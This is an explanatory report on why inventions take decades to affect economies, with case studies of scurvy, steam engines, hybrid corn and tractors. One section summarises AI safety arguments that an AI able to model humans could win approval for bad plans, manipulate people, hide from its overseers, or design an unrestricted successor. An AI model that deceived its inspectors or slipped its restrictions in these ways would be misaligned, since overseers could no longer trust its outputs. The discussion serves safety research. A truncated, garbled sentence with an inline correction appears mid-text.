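# Knowledge delays and physical delays between invention and impact, and which of them AI could shorten

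## What an invention-to-impact lag is, and which AI is in question

An invention-to-impact lag is the time between a working invention and its visible effect on output, productivity or welfare across an economy. For steam, electricity and the computer, it lasted decades. Part of the lag is spent finding a better design, new uses, a cheap way to make the invention and a sensible way to organize work around it. Another part would remain even if everyone already knew these things, because old machinery is still usable for years, new factories take time to reach full output, and regulators want to see trials.

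A lag is the time between two of four dates in an invention's history: when someone first makes it work, when someone first sells it or uses it for profit, when a large share of its potential users have adopted it, and when economists can see its effect in productivity statistics. A figure for a lag means little unless the reader knows which two dates it covers.

The length of a lag depends on which date counts as the start, as the computer shows. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) note in *General Purpose Technologies* that large mainframes were used to forecast the 1952 American presidential election, nineteen years before Intel's first microprocessor. They thought that computers were only beginning to show up in the productivity figures in 2005, which makes the lag about fifty years from the mainframe or a little over thirty from the microprocessor. They date the start of an era to when the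 technology reaches a one percent share in the median industry, which gives 1971 for computing and 1894 for electricity (though 1879 and 1882 also have good claims). This rule is sensible, but it starts the count well after the first working machine and so leaves out any trouble inventors had before then.

### Two ways to measure the spread

Most research on the spread of technologies concerns the third date, wide adoption. Two common measures are the number of years from invention to 50 percent adoption and the number of years from 5 percent to 50 percent adoption.

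Both come out of the same curve. If a researcher plots the share of possible users who have adopted a technology against time, the result is usually a stretched S: slow, then fast, then slow again. It fits beta-blockers across American states and the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors in four cities, among many other cases. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, give the standard formula, the logistic curve:

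L(t) = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))

Here t is time, δ₁ is the ceiling that adoption finally reaches, δ₃ is the speed, and δ₂ slides the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption reaches half the ceiling at t = −δ₂/δ₃, and subtracting the year of invention from that date gives the invention-to-50 measure. The 5-to-50 measure works out at ln 19/δ₃, or about 2.94/δ₃, so it depends on speed alone. (Both results take the percentages as shares of the ceiling. If only 40 percent of possible users ever adopt, half of all users is a mark the technology never reaches.)

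Suppose a technology takes forty years after its invention to reach 5 percent adoption and then spreads at a speed of 0.2 a year. It takes about 15 years to go from 5 to 50 percent, and about 55 years to go from invention to 50 percent. A poor or expensive early design would slow adoption during the first forty years, which the 5-to-50 measure leaves out.

Neither number identifies a cause. Comin and Mestieri describe several theories that produce the same S-shaped adoption curve. In "epidemic" models, people fail to adopt a profitable technology because they don't know enough about it, and they can learn about it only from existing users. In "probit" models, everyone may be fully informed, but firms differ in what they would gain or pay, so they switch at different times. A researcher who has only the adoption curve can't tell whether late adopters lacked information or a reason to switch.

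Another weakness of counting adopters is that a firm counts the same whether one worker uses the new machine or all of them do. When Comin and colleagues measured the volume of use instead, the logistic curve fitted badly in 53 percent of 3,921 combinations of technology and country.

### How long countries have taken

The best-known cross-country estimate is based on volumes. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. "Adopted" here means that a country had begun to use the technology, not that half its people or firms had it.

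Records of first use are patchy, so Comin and Hobijn infer when a country started using a technology from how its use grew afterwards. In their model, a technology arrives as a stream of improved versions. The first few that a country adopts raise productivity a lot and later ones raise it less, so use climbs steeply at first and then flattens towards a steady trend. If one country's curve is flattening faster than another's at a given moment, after allowing for income, that country must have started more recently. They estimate the common shape of the curve from American data, which they trust most, and then find the starting date that best fits each other country. For steam and motor merchant ships, the method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Those dates are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years after the first American steamboat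 patent in 1788.

The average therefore hides a very wide spread. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in an earlier version of the same paper where the mean was 47 years, put the median at 35 and the standard deviation at 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation and differences between countries for 18 percent; most of the remainder they could not explain. Comin and Mestieri applied a close relative of the method to 25 technologies and got a mean of 44 years, a median of 38 and a standard deviation of 35. A few of their results, in years:

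| Technology | Year of invention | Mean lag | Fastest tenth of countries, at most | Slowest tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 121 | 50 | 180 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 50 | 8 | 88 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 11 | 65 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 59 | 18 | 69 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 14 | 7 | 26 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 16 | 12 | 19 |
| Internet | 1983 | 7 | 1 | 11 |

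The newest estimate comes from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo. It extends the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries, now including mobile networks and renewable energy. The mean lag is 41 years, with 2 years for fourth-generation mobile networks and 56 for solar power.

Lags have plainly got shorter. In the 2008 version, the lag between a technology's invention and a country's adoption of it was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that the technology was invented. Some of this may be because the data stop in 2003, so they cannot contain a lag of more than twenty years for something invented in 1983. But that can't explain all of the shortening, since Comin and Hobijn found almost the same rate before 1950 as after it. Recent inventions can still have long lags, as solar power shows.

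Individual lag estimates can be unreliable. Comin and Hobijn discarded 394 of their 1,278 estimates because those estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The lag also depends on which invention date is used. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype and get a lag of 37 years, but electric cabs were operating in cities in the 1890s, and counting from then would roughly triple the lag.

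The larger problem is that the 45 years run from the working invention to the start of use in the average country, and for most countries that invention came from abroad. In Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend, a technology invented in 1820 took about 39 years to reach Western countries and about 88 to reach the others. The average therefore reflects how inventions cross borders as much as how they become useful, and it stops before the productivity effect begins. It shows that delays of decades are normal, but it is not an estimate of the invention-to-impact lag.

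### What counts as an impact

The fourth date needs a measure of productivity, usually total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs of labour and capital. In the simplest version, economists write output as Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, α is the weight on capital and A is total factor productivity. If output rises 3 percent in a year while capital rises 4 percent and labour 1 percent, and α is 0.3, then A has grown by 3 − 1.2 − 0.7 = 1.1 percent. Output per hour of work is a cruder measure, since it rises whenever firms buy more machines, even if they use them no better than before. Economists can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as the remainder, which includes any errors in measuring capital or output.

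A single invention rarely changes an economy-wide statistic. The most likely to do so are general-purpose technologies, such as steam or electricity, which have many uses, much room for improvement and a strong need for complementary inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau borrow three tests for them from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. The technology should spread to most sectors, keep improving and so get cheaper for its users, and make new products and processes easier to invent. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies pass each test to some extent, so the label is a matter of degree. Electricity did better on the first test and computing on the other two. The price of computing fell at least a hundred times faster than the price of electricity had.

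The productivity paradox is that a general-purpose technology can spread quickly while productivity growth stays low or even falls. Jovanovic and Rousseau found this in the electrical and computer eras, when output per hour grew more slowly than in the decades just before the technology arrived.

### An AI confined to science and engineering

If part of that wait was for technical knowledge, an AI that supplied it might shorten the wait. This report considers a science-and-engineering AI, which is narrower than the AI systems most people have used. It is trained and used only on scientific and technical matters, and kept from modelling humans or itself. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in 2020 under the name "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which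 are methods for inspecting what a trained network is computing, to check that it was not modelling anything else.

The developers of such a system let it learn physics, chemistry, mathematics, protein folding and how materials behave under load, but withhold information about psychology, persuasion, what customers want, how workers respond to new routines and how officials make decisions. They must also stop it from getting around this limit, because a system that thinks only about engineering might still design a second AI without the restriction. Hubinger saw two ways to do this, neither of them proven: prevent the model from running any goal-directed search, or make sure that any search it runs looks only one step ahead.

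The fullest case for giving up so much is "Thoughts on Human Models", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, announced in its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019). In it, Kumar and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine an advanced AI that designs a transit system for a new city. People inspect the plans and think they look good. How much they have learned from this depends on what the AI knows. If it knows about transit and nothing about people, a bad plan will look good only by accident. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have found a plan that wins approval without deserving it.

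Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate plans are good, good plans always pass inspection, and bad plans from an AI without a human model pass 5 percent of the time. A plan that passes is then good with a probability of about 95 percent. If half of the bad plans from an AI with a human model pass, that probability drops to 67 percent, even though the inspection is the same. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits and compare it to a pupil who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They admit that leaving out human models does not entirely solve the problem, because engineers who reject odd-looking designs and then adjust the system also slowly select for designs that fool them. They think this pressure is much weaker.

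Kumar and Garrabrant's other main worry is bugs. A malfunctioning AI seems less dangerous to them if it is working on an abstract puzzle than if it has a detailed account of human preferences, because a flipped sign could make it pursue the opposite of those preferences. Good psychological models also make it easier for an AI to manipulate people or hide from them. And if an AI accurately encodes and cares about human values, outsiders can threaten the things it cares about. Two further concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be capable of suffering, and predicting goal-seeking creatures might produce goal-seeking parts inside the machine, although Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk from such parts is small.

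I find nothing decisive in thisÔ

(Correction: the unfinished line just above, beginning "I find nothing", is a slip and should be deleted. The section continues here.)

Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that these arguments are decisive, and they list several difficulties. The hardest one for this subject is that technical problems are not clearly separate from information about people. A transit system is for people, so even stating the problem tells the machine something about them, and a set of puzzles reveals something about whoever wrote it. The layout of a factory depends on both geometry and how people work together. They also expect an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to form models of humans than one that learns from human text and video. The large language models of 2026 learn from human text, so by that standard they are not science-and-engineering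 AIs, however well they do mathematics.

Hubinger raised a different objection, about safety. An AI barred from thinking about people cannot help align later AI systems with people, yet the technology it produces could make those systems easier to build. How useful it would be in the meantime depends largely on what made up the long delays between past inventions and their impact.

When a great invention took decades to make people better off, the lag can be divided into two parts. The knowledge delay is the part that would have vanished if the people involved had been given the right answer at the start. The constraint delay is the part that would have remained even then. The first question is how much of the lag was each kind of delay. The second is how many of the missing answers could have come from an AI that knew everything about a technology, such as steelmaking, but nothing about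 the people who worked with it.

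## How to tell missing knowledge from physical and social constraints

We can split a lag into its knowledge delay and its constraint delay by estimating how long the impact would have taken if people had had all the knowledge they lacked on the day the invention first worked. If the real lag was forty years and the lag with that knowledge would have been fifteen, the knowledge delay was twenty-five years and the constraint delay was fifteen.

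Nobody can run this experiment, so the second number is always an estimate. The best clue is usually what happened after someone found the missing knowledge. If everyone adopted the invention within two years, physical and social constraints probably caused little of the delay, unless they had eased while the knowledge was missing.

The test also depends on who receives the answer and whether they believe it. The answer should go to whoever's decision is holding up the impact. For a cure for a disease at sea, that may be the officials who buy the ship's stores rather than the ship's surgeon. Belief is harder to deal with. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (1999), in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, points out that "knowing is not believing". He calls knowledge "tight" when a society's standards of evidence make people confident enough to act on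 it. A complete answer should therefore include its proof and explanation. Doubts that these would settle count as missing knowledge, while any that would remain count as constraints, as do rules that require a regulator to see its own trials.

### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Mokyr divides knowledge into beliefs about nature, which he calls useful knowledge, and techniques, which are instructions for doing something with nature. In his later book *The Gifts of Athena*, he calls them propositional and prescriptive knowledge, according to *The New Knowledge Economy*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. Roughly, they are knowing why and knowing how. One person can know how without knowing why, as when a plumber fixes a leak without having studied hydraulics. But Mokyr argues that a technique is hard to improve if nobody knows why it works. His example is Edward Jenner's smallpox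 vaccination of 1796, which led to no other vaccines until scientists had accepted the germ theory of disease.

Dividing knowledge into four kinds helps explain lags. The most familiar kind is designs and science, which cover what to build and why it works. Anyone who has this knowledge can write it down.

Another is know-how that people gain only by running a process. Mokyr notes that a teacher can explain how to play the violin but can't pass on everything that Itzhak Perlman does. Other know-how could go into a manual, but nobody writes it down. In the counterfactual test, we assume people receive all of this know-how, which no real adviser could give them. The knowledge delay is therefore an upper limit on the time good advice could have saved.

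Under the counterfactual test, years of experiments count as knowledge delay, because someone who already had the answer wouldn't need to run them. But an AI that doesn't have the answer may still have to wait for the results. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* treats experiments and data as a separate obstacle to technical progress, alongside deep intelligence, routine labour, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation, though he admits that the five aren't independent.

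The third kind of knowledge is how to organize people and work. Mokyr mostly leaves this out because he limits useful knowledge to natural phenomena and excludes psychology and sociology, though he concedes that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. His definition covers roughly what a science-and-engineering AI would be allowed to learn.

Finally, some knowledge exists but has not spread, or people have heard it and don't believe it. Mokyr uses the term "access costs" for the time and money it takes to find out what somebody else knows. If these are high enough, the knowledge might as well not exist. This may be the most common problem. Comin and Mestieri observe that most companies do no significant research and are well behind the best technology available, so their main concern is acquiring what others have already invented.

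### Three kinds of constraint

Physical constraints include the buildings and machines already in place, scarce materials, and the time that natural processes take. A plant breeder who knows which cross to make still has to wait for the crop to grow. Social constraints include rules, trust and skills. A lack of skills is a social constraint if some people already have them, and missing knowledge if nobody does. If nobody knows how to weld a new alloy, knowledge is missing, but if ten people know and industry needs ten thousand, the delay is the time it takes to train the rest.

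Wages, fuel prices and market size are economic constraints, which don't fit neatly under either "informational" or "physical". Suppose a machine costs £100 a year to own and run, and does the work of two people who each earn £40 a year. Their employer would lose £20 a year by buying it, so he is right to wait even if he knows everything about the machine and nothing physical stops him from installing it. If wages rise by 2 percent a year, the machine will break even after about eleven years, when each worker earns £50.

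Those eleven years are a constraint delay by the counterfactual test, because perfect information about this machine would not shorten them. But if an engineer worked out how to provide the same machine for £75 a year, the owner would buy it at once. An economic constraint is a gap between what a technology costs and what it saves, and either a change in prices or a better design can close it. Unlike a delay caused by ignorance, a delay caused by an economic constraint may do no harm, since adopting the machine early, at a wage of £40, would have wasted money.

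Economists' theories of slow adoption cover several of these causes. Besides epidemic models (missing information) and probit models (differing costs and profits), Comin and Mestieri describe two more. One combines trust and market size: a technology becomes respectable as more people use it, while competition for resources limits the number of users. In the other, missing knowledge slows the first adopters, who are still trying out several options. Once a few have settled on one, everyone else copies them. Only the history of a particular case can show which of these causes was at work.

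### Scurvy

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. It rots the gums, weakens the limbs and eventually kills, and it used to strike crews who had lived on salted food for months. On Commodore Anson's voyage round the world, which began in 1740, 1,051 of the 1,955 men died, nearly all from scurvy (Lloyd, 1963, *The Conquest of Scurvy*).

Sailors knew of a remedy for scurvy centuries before the Royal Navy made lemon juice standard issue in 1795. The James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?* recounts that Vasco da Gama sent ashore for oranges for his sick crew in 1498, Sir Richard Hawkins praised oranges and lemons as a certain remedy in 1593, and John Woodall, surgeon-general of the East India Company, wanted lemon juice on every ship in 1617.

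In between, a naval surgeon named James Lind tested treatments for scurvy. His own account, which Hughes (1975) quotes in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, says the trial began on 20 May 1747. His book came out in 1753. Some histories give other dates (Lloyd puts the trial in 1746, and Mokyr gives that year for the book). Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy, gave them the same basic diet, and added a different treatment for each pair: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic and mustard seed, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other was soon well enough to nurse the rest.

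Lloyd calls the long delay that followed "criminal". Ulrich Tröhler, in a 2003 commentary for the James Lind Library, is more forgiving, at least about the first thirty years. In 1754 the Navy's Sick and Hurt Board rejected a proposal to supply sailors with fruit juice, but the Board was receiving a flood of suggested cures, and lemon juice was an old one. Lind hadn't made the choice easy, because his trial takes up only four pages of a 450-page book and, as *Who was James Lind?* finds, he never clearly states that citrus juice is a cure. He thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion with several causes, including foul air. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that, given this theory, the trial looks much less decisive than it does to a modern reader.

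Lind also recommended a form of the remedy that barely worked. Since fresh fruit rots at sea, he suggested heating the juice for several hours until it became a syrup, known as "rob". When Hughes made some to Lind's recipe, half the vitamin C disappeared during preparation, and only 13 percent was left after 28 days. Wyatt, in *James Lind and the Prevention of Scurvy*, defended rob because it saved space. By his figures, five litres of hold could carry about 4 grams of vitamin C as whole oranges or 125 grams as fresh rob, and the rob would still contain about 30 grams after 28 days. Hughes replied that scurvy appears after 90 to 200 days at sea, when almost none would be left. Hughes's argument seems stronger, since surgeons tried rob repeatedly and gave up on it.

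So a fair test of the syrup could persuade the Navy that citrus didn't work. The Navy preferred malt wort, an infusion that was cheap and easy to store but contained almost no vitamin C. Captain Cook lost remarkably few men on his second voyage and gave malt some of the credit, though he had also picked up fresh vegetables along the way. Joseph Banks had better evidence from Cook's first voyage, where he treated his own early symptoms with lemon juice, but Lloyd notes that Banks's journal wasn't published until 1896.

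Two kinds of evidence helped persuade the Navy. Surgeons in the American War of Independence collected figures from whole fleets, and in 1793 a fleet carrying lemon juice preserved with alcohol reached Madras free of scurvy after nineteen weeks without entering a port. The physician Gilbert Blane, by then a member of the Board, used that voyage to win the order of 1795.

Telling the Board in 1753 that lemon juice cures scurvy would have changed nothing, because it had already heard this. A complete answer would have explained that the body needs a substance found in fresh citrus but hardly at all in malt, that long heating destroys it, that alcohol preserves the juice, and that a small daily dose is enough. That explanation could have spared the Board decades of confusion. Tröhler repeats a story that when the First Lord of the Admiralty asked to see a scurvy patient at the Navy's Haslar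 hospital in 1797, the staff could not find one. If that is right, buying and distributing the juice took about two years, and missing knowledge accounts for most of the 42 years between Lind's book and the order. The Navy lacked convincing proof that the juice worked and a good way to preserve it.

Two years is probably too low an estimate for the constraints, though. Lloyd stresses that Lind had less influence than Blane, and that nobody had the authority to choose between the rival cures. According to Hektoen International, the Admiralty rejected Blane's first request for lemon juice partly because lemons were too expensive. By 1795 Britain was at war and a healthy crew was worth more. Sutton (2003), in *Putrid gums and ‘Dead Men’s Cloaths’*, checked the papers of Lind's ship and found almost no recorded sickness until it returned to port. He suspects that official culture also discouraged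 reporting illness, which an explanation of vitamin C would not have changed.

Merchant ships show how much these constraints could matter. Their owners could have copied the Navy's remedy at any time, but Lloyd reports that merchant ships did not get similar rules until 1867, 72 years after the Navy, and that owners had evaded an earlier law by issuing adulterated juice or none.

Even the Navy's success was fragile, because nobody knew why the juice worked. Harrison, in *Scurvy on sea and land*, finds that people went on counting fatigue, weather and low spirits among the causes of scurvy. Around the time of the Crimean War, the Admiralty replaced lemon juice with West Indian lime juice, which was cheaper but, by Lloyd's figures, had about half the vitamin C. Polar explorers then fell ill despite carrying juice, and by 1900 doctors again doubted the cure. *Causality and scientific explanation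 of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* lists remaining puzzles, such as why boiling or contact with copper ruined the juice. The Navy had cleared scurvy from the fleet without knowing how the juice worked, but the Admiralty needed that knowledge to foresee the risk of changing it.

### When a constraint belongs to the design

Fresh fruit rots, but this physical constraint didn't prevent ships from carrying the remedy, because sailors needed only something in the juice. Gillespie's *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer* describes a Dutch ship, captured in 1782, with more than 1,200 gallons of lime juice in its casks. The juice had been clarified with isinglass, a substance made from fish membranes, and Gillespie's hospital found it "little inferior" to fresh juice. A form of the remedy that kept far better than fresh fruit therefore existed thirteen years before the British order.

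Suppose two new lamps each use a fifth of the electricity of an ordinary bulb. The first fits existing sockets, and the second needs new wiring. Suppose also that bulbs last two years and wiring lasts forty, that their ages are evenly spread, and that households replace each only when it wears out. Half of all homes could then have the first lamp within one year, but the second would take twenty years to reach as many homes.

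If a company knows only how to make the second lamp, old wiring delays it by nineteen years, and no amount of information about that lamp will remove the delay. With the design of the first lamp, the company would have avoided the delay entirely. Whether the delay counts as a constraint therefore depends on whether the "complete answer" is supposed to cover how to make a particular design succeed, or which design would work best with the old sockets already in place.

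The broader question is more useful for judging what an AI could do, because a good engineer would look for a lamp that fits the old wiring. It is also easier to abuse, because an optimist could assume that a cleverer design would have avoided any constraint. A historian should count old wiring as a knowledge delay only after showing that a compatible lamp was possible with the materials of the time, ideally by pointing to one that someone later built. Some constraints apply to every design. Both lamps need factories, and a drug that people will take for ten years may have harms that appear only in the tenth, however well chemists understand the molecule.

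Getting around one constraint can also create another. If the compatible lamp needs a converter that triples its price, households no longer have to wait for their wiring to wear out, but they may wait until electricity is expensive enough to justify buying the lamp. To choose between the lamps, the designer has to know which sockets are in people's homes and how much people would pay to avoid rewiring. A science-and-engineering AI could learn about the sockets, but someone else would have to tell it how much people would pay.

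## Waiting for better designs in steam engines, hybrid corn and tractors

Some inventions spread slowly because their early versions are not worth buying. Economists have measured three such cases: the steam engine, hybrid corn and the farm tractor. In each case, adoption sped up after someone found a better design, which suggests a knowledge delay. But prices also changed during the wait, so better designs don't explain all of the increase in adoption.

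### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's engine, which British mines used to pump out water, burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. It wasted much of the heat because the whole cylinder had to cool at every stroke to condense the steam. James Watt's engine, which he patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot and coal use fell to 12.5 pounds. By raising the pressure of the steam, engineers got this down to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth, as the economic historian Nicholas Crafts reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). (His paper gives these as pounds per horsepower per year, which must be a slip for per hour.)

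Coal is only part of the cost of steam power. Crafts also collected estimates of the full cost, including interest, depreciation and wages, to a textile mill in a place with cheap coal, such as Manchester. His figure for 1760 is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, and the last row combines costs for 1910 with horsepower for 1907.

| Year | Price of engine per horsepower (£) | Yearly cost per horsepower (£) | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower in Britain |
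|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 42 | 33.5 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | 56 | 20.4 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | 60 | 20.4 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1870 | 25 | 8.0 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1907–10 | 15 | 4.0 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

Watt's engine cut the yearly cost of steam power by about two-fifths, but the cost was no lower in 1830 than in 1800. Since other prices fell in that period, steam power in the textile districts became slightly more expensive in real terms. Many businesses were better off with a water wheel. Steam only matched water power in Britain in 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. In the United States, steam didn't overtake water until the 1860s.

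High-pressure steam does more work per pound of coal, but it needs a much stronger boiler. An engineer named Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where tin mines used them. The engines made economic sense for textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s.

Part of the reason for this gap was that coal was very expensive in Cornwall. If an engine runs for 3,000 hours a year and high pressure saves 7.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, it saves about ten tons of coal a year per horsepower. If the stronger boiler and extra repairs cost £5 a year per horsepower, switching to high pressure saves money where coal costs £1 a ton but loses money where it costs 5 shillings (a quarter of a pound). Part of the delay in Manchester's mills was therefore economic, because their coal was cheap.

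Crafts used growth accounting to estimate when steam began to matter to the whole economy. He counted the growth in steam power per worker, weighted by the share of national income that went to the engines' owners, and the fall in the cost of that power. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Saving £3.90 on each of 9.659 million horsepower comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP, which adds roughly 0.05 percent a year over the forty years.

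He did the same for railways and added the two together. Steam added 0.01 percentage points to the yearly growth of output per worker in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–30. Its contribution rose to 0.20 in 1830–50 and 0.38 in 1850–70, then fell to 0.21 in 1870–1910. Even at its peak, it was smaller than the 0.68 points a year that computing and telecommunications added in the United States in 1974–90.

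The working paper puts the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after the engine. Both figures fit the estimates, because 1850 was 81 years after Watt's patent and 1870 was 101 years after it.

But railways account for 0.26 of the 0.38 points at the 1850–70 peak. Stationary engines, which drove mills and pumps, contributed the other 0.12, and slightly more, 0.14, after 1870. So the date of the peak depends on when Britain built its railways as well as when engineers built a good engine.

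These estimates leave out spillovers, meaning gains to other businesses that nobody paid the engine's owner for. Crafts thinks they were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. They may have been larger later. The Corliss engine, which first came to Britain in 1861, had more sophisticated valves that saved fuel and delivered power more evenly. Crafts cites Rosenberg and Trajtenberg's argument that this helped manufacturers operate on a larger scale and cluster together. Including such gains would make steam's main impact look even later.

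Mill owners waited just over seventy years after 1769 for high-pressure engines with Lancashire boilers. If Watt had received complete instructions for both in 1769, they would probably have removed only part of that delay, because reliable high-pressure engines required better boiler manufacture as well as better design. Instructions alone would not have equipped the workshops. Nor would they have built the railways, which had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s and had absorbed capital worth 30 percent of GDP by 1855.

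The science of 1769 could not have produced these instructions by itself. Physicists did not explain why high pressure saves coal until after 1850, and engineers then put much more effort into using it. But Woolf had managed without the explanation, so anyone with a boiler that could take the pressure could have discovered the saving by experiment. The boiler seems to have been the harder problem. Crafts does not separate the time spent designing it from the time spent learning to make it.

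### Hybrid corn

Researchers can measure how long farmers waited for good hybrid corn separately from how long they took to accept it. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) used this distinction to explain why Iowa's farmers adopted the new seed so much earlier than Georgia's.

To make hybrid corn, a breeder first fertilizes corn plants with their own pollen for at least four years, discarding the poor ones. The resulting "inbred lines" are weak, but crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigour, and some crosses yield much more than ordinary corn. G. H. Shull proposed this method in 1908. It was impractical at first because the seed grew on one of the weak inbred parents, so the seed was scarce, expensive and the wrong size for ordinary planting machines.

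Donald Jones solved the problem in 1918 with the double cross. The breeder crosses four inbred lines in two pairs, then crosses the offspring of one pair with the offspring of the other. The seed that farmers buy therefore grows on a vigorous plant, which produces plenty of it. But commercial quantities of hybrids from the Iowa and Indiana research stations did not reach farmers until 1933. Hybrids then rose from 6 percent of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940.

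A hybrid that does well in Iowa may do badly in Georgia, where the growing season, insects and diseases are different. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "a method of inventing", which breeders had to apply again in each region. He fitted the logistic curve to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. The curve's ceiling showed how much of the land would eventually use hybrid seed. The date at which a region reached 10 percent of that ceiling showed when suitable seed became available, and the steepness of the curve showed how fast farmers accepted it.

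Ten percent may sound like a measure of acceptance, so Griliches checked that date against the first year in which hybrids clearly beat the old varieties in each region's official yield tests. The two dates put the regions in nearly the same order (the rank correlation was 0.93), with the 10 percent mark coming about two years later on average.

The table gives his estimates for five states, with the steepness of each curve converted into years.

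| State | Year it reached 10 percent of ceiling | Years from 10 to 90 percent of ceiling | Ceiling (percent of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100 |
| Nebraska | 1939 | 7.1 | 97 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 12.9 | 80 |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80 |

By these curves, Georgia reached half of its ceiling about 14.5 years after Iowa reached half of its own. About 12.3 of those years came from Georgia's later start and only 2.2 from its slower acceptance. For most of that time Georgia's farmers had no good hybrid to plant, so it would be mostly wrong to blame the delay on their being backward.

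Griliches thought that some regions waited longer for a suitable hybrid because seed companies went first to the places where they expected the most profit. Jones worked in Connecticut, but the business took off in the Corn Belt of the Midwest, which had far more customers. Selling was also cheaper there. Salesmen called on almost every large Corn Belt farm, but in the South, where farms grew less corn and were more isolated, companies had to sell through shops. Public research stations also mattered. Those in Wisconsin and Minnesota started early, while most southern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s.

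The statistical support for this is mixed. When Griliches compared individual states, the correlation between the density of the corn market and the date of availability was only −0.44. It rose to −0.82 when he grouped districts by the year they started, but averaging out local differences tends to strengthen correlations. He also relied partly on interviews, in which executives of the major seed companies said market size was one of their main reasons for entering a region.

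He also used profit to explain how quickly farmers accepted hybrids. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he estimated that hybrids yielded 15 to 20 percent more than the old varieties almost everywhere. An extra 20 percent is 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 bushels on land that yields 15. The farmer with the better land gains more and can more easily see the difference between the old corn and the new. Usual corn yields and corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed between states. Low profits also explain the low ceilings in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where many farmers would have lost money on the seed.

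Griliches admits that he could not easily tell whether farmers were slow to adopt hybrid corn because they had little to gain or because they had less money and education, since people in places with poor corn were usually poor. When he added a measure of living standards to his 1957 regressions, it made no significant difference.

Griliches's "availability" and "acceptance" each include both knowledge delay and constraint delay. Farmers doubted that the new corn was any good, and almost none planted all their land with it the first time. Some of that caution came from missing knowledge, because complete proof would have removed it. The wait for seed to become available included a constraint delay, the years that plants take to grow.

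If Shull had known in 1908 about the double cross and the best lines to use, he would still have needed at least four years of inbreeding, two seasons of crossing, and time to multiply the seed. Iowa farmers could hardly have had hybrid seed before about 1915. They got it in 1933, so missing knowledge may explain up to about 18 years of the 25-year delay.

Ten of those eighteen years were spent waiting for the double cross, which needed no new material or machine. A clever breeder might have thought of it in 1908. But breeders could find out which inbred lines would combine well only by growing them, one season at a time. The South waited longer largely for economic reasons. Breeders knew the method, but few had enough reason to apply it there. A cheaper way of developing hybrids could have shortened that wait even if southern farmers bought no more seed.

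### Tractors

In 1920, American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules. By 1960 they had about 3 million, and tractors were doing the work. Historians have often thought this change too slow, because a mid-sized tractor, adjusted for inflation, cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when far more farmers bought one. The usual explanations are that farmers couldn't borrow enough or that their farms were too small.

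*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) argues that no such barriers are needed to explain slow adoption. In its model, farmers know everything relevant and can rent any machine, horse or field by the year. Each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, workers and land. Habits and access to loans play no role, so farmers go without a tractor only when using one would be less profitable.

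A tractor's yearly rent in this model is its price today minus the discounted price it will fetch next year, or p(t) − p(t+1)/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate. The user also pays for fuel and repairs. At a 5 percent interest rate, a $1,000 tractor that will sell for $800 next year has a rent of $238. If everyone expects a better model to cut its resale price to $700, the rent rises to $333. Farmers therefore have a reason to wait when they expect tractors to improve quickly.

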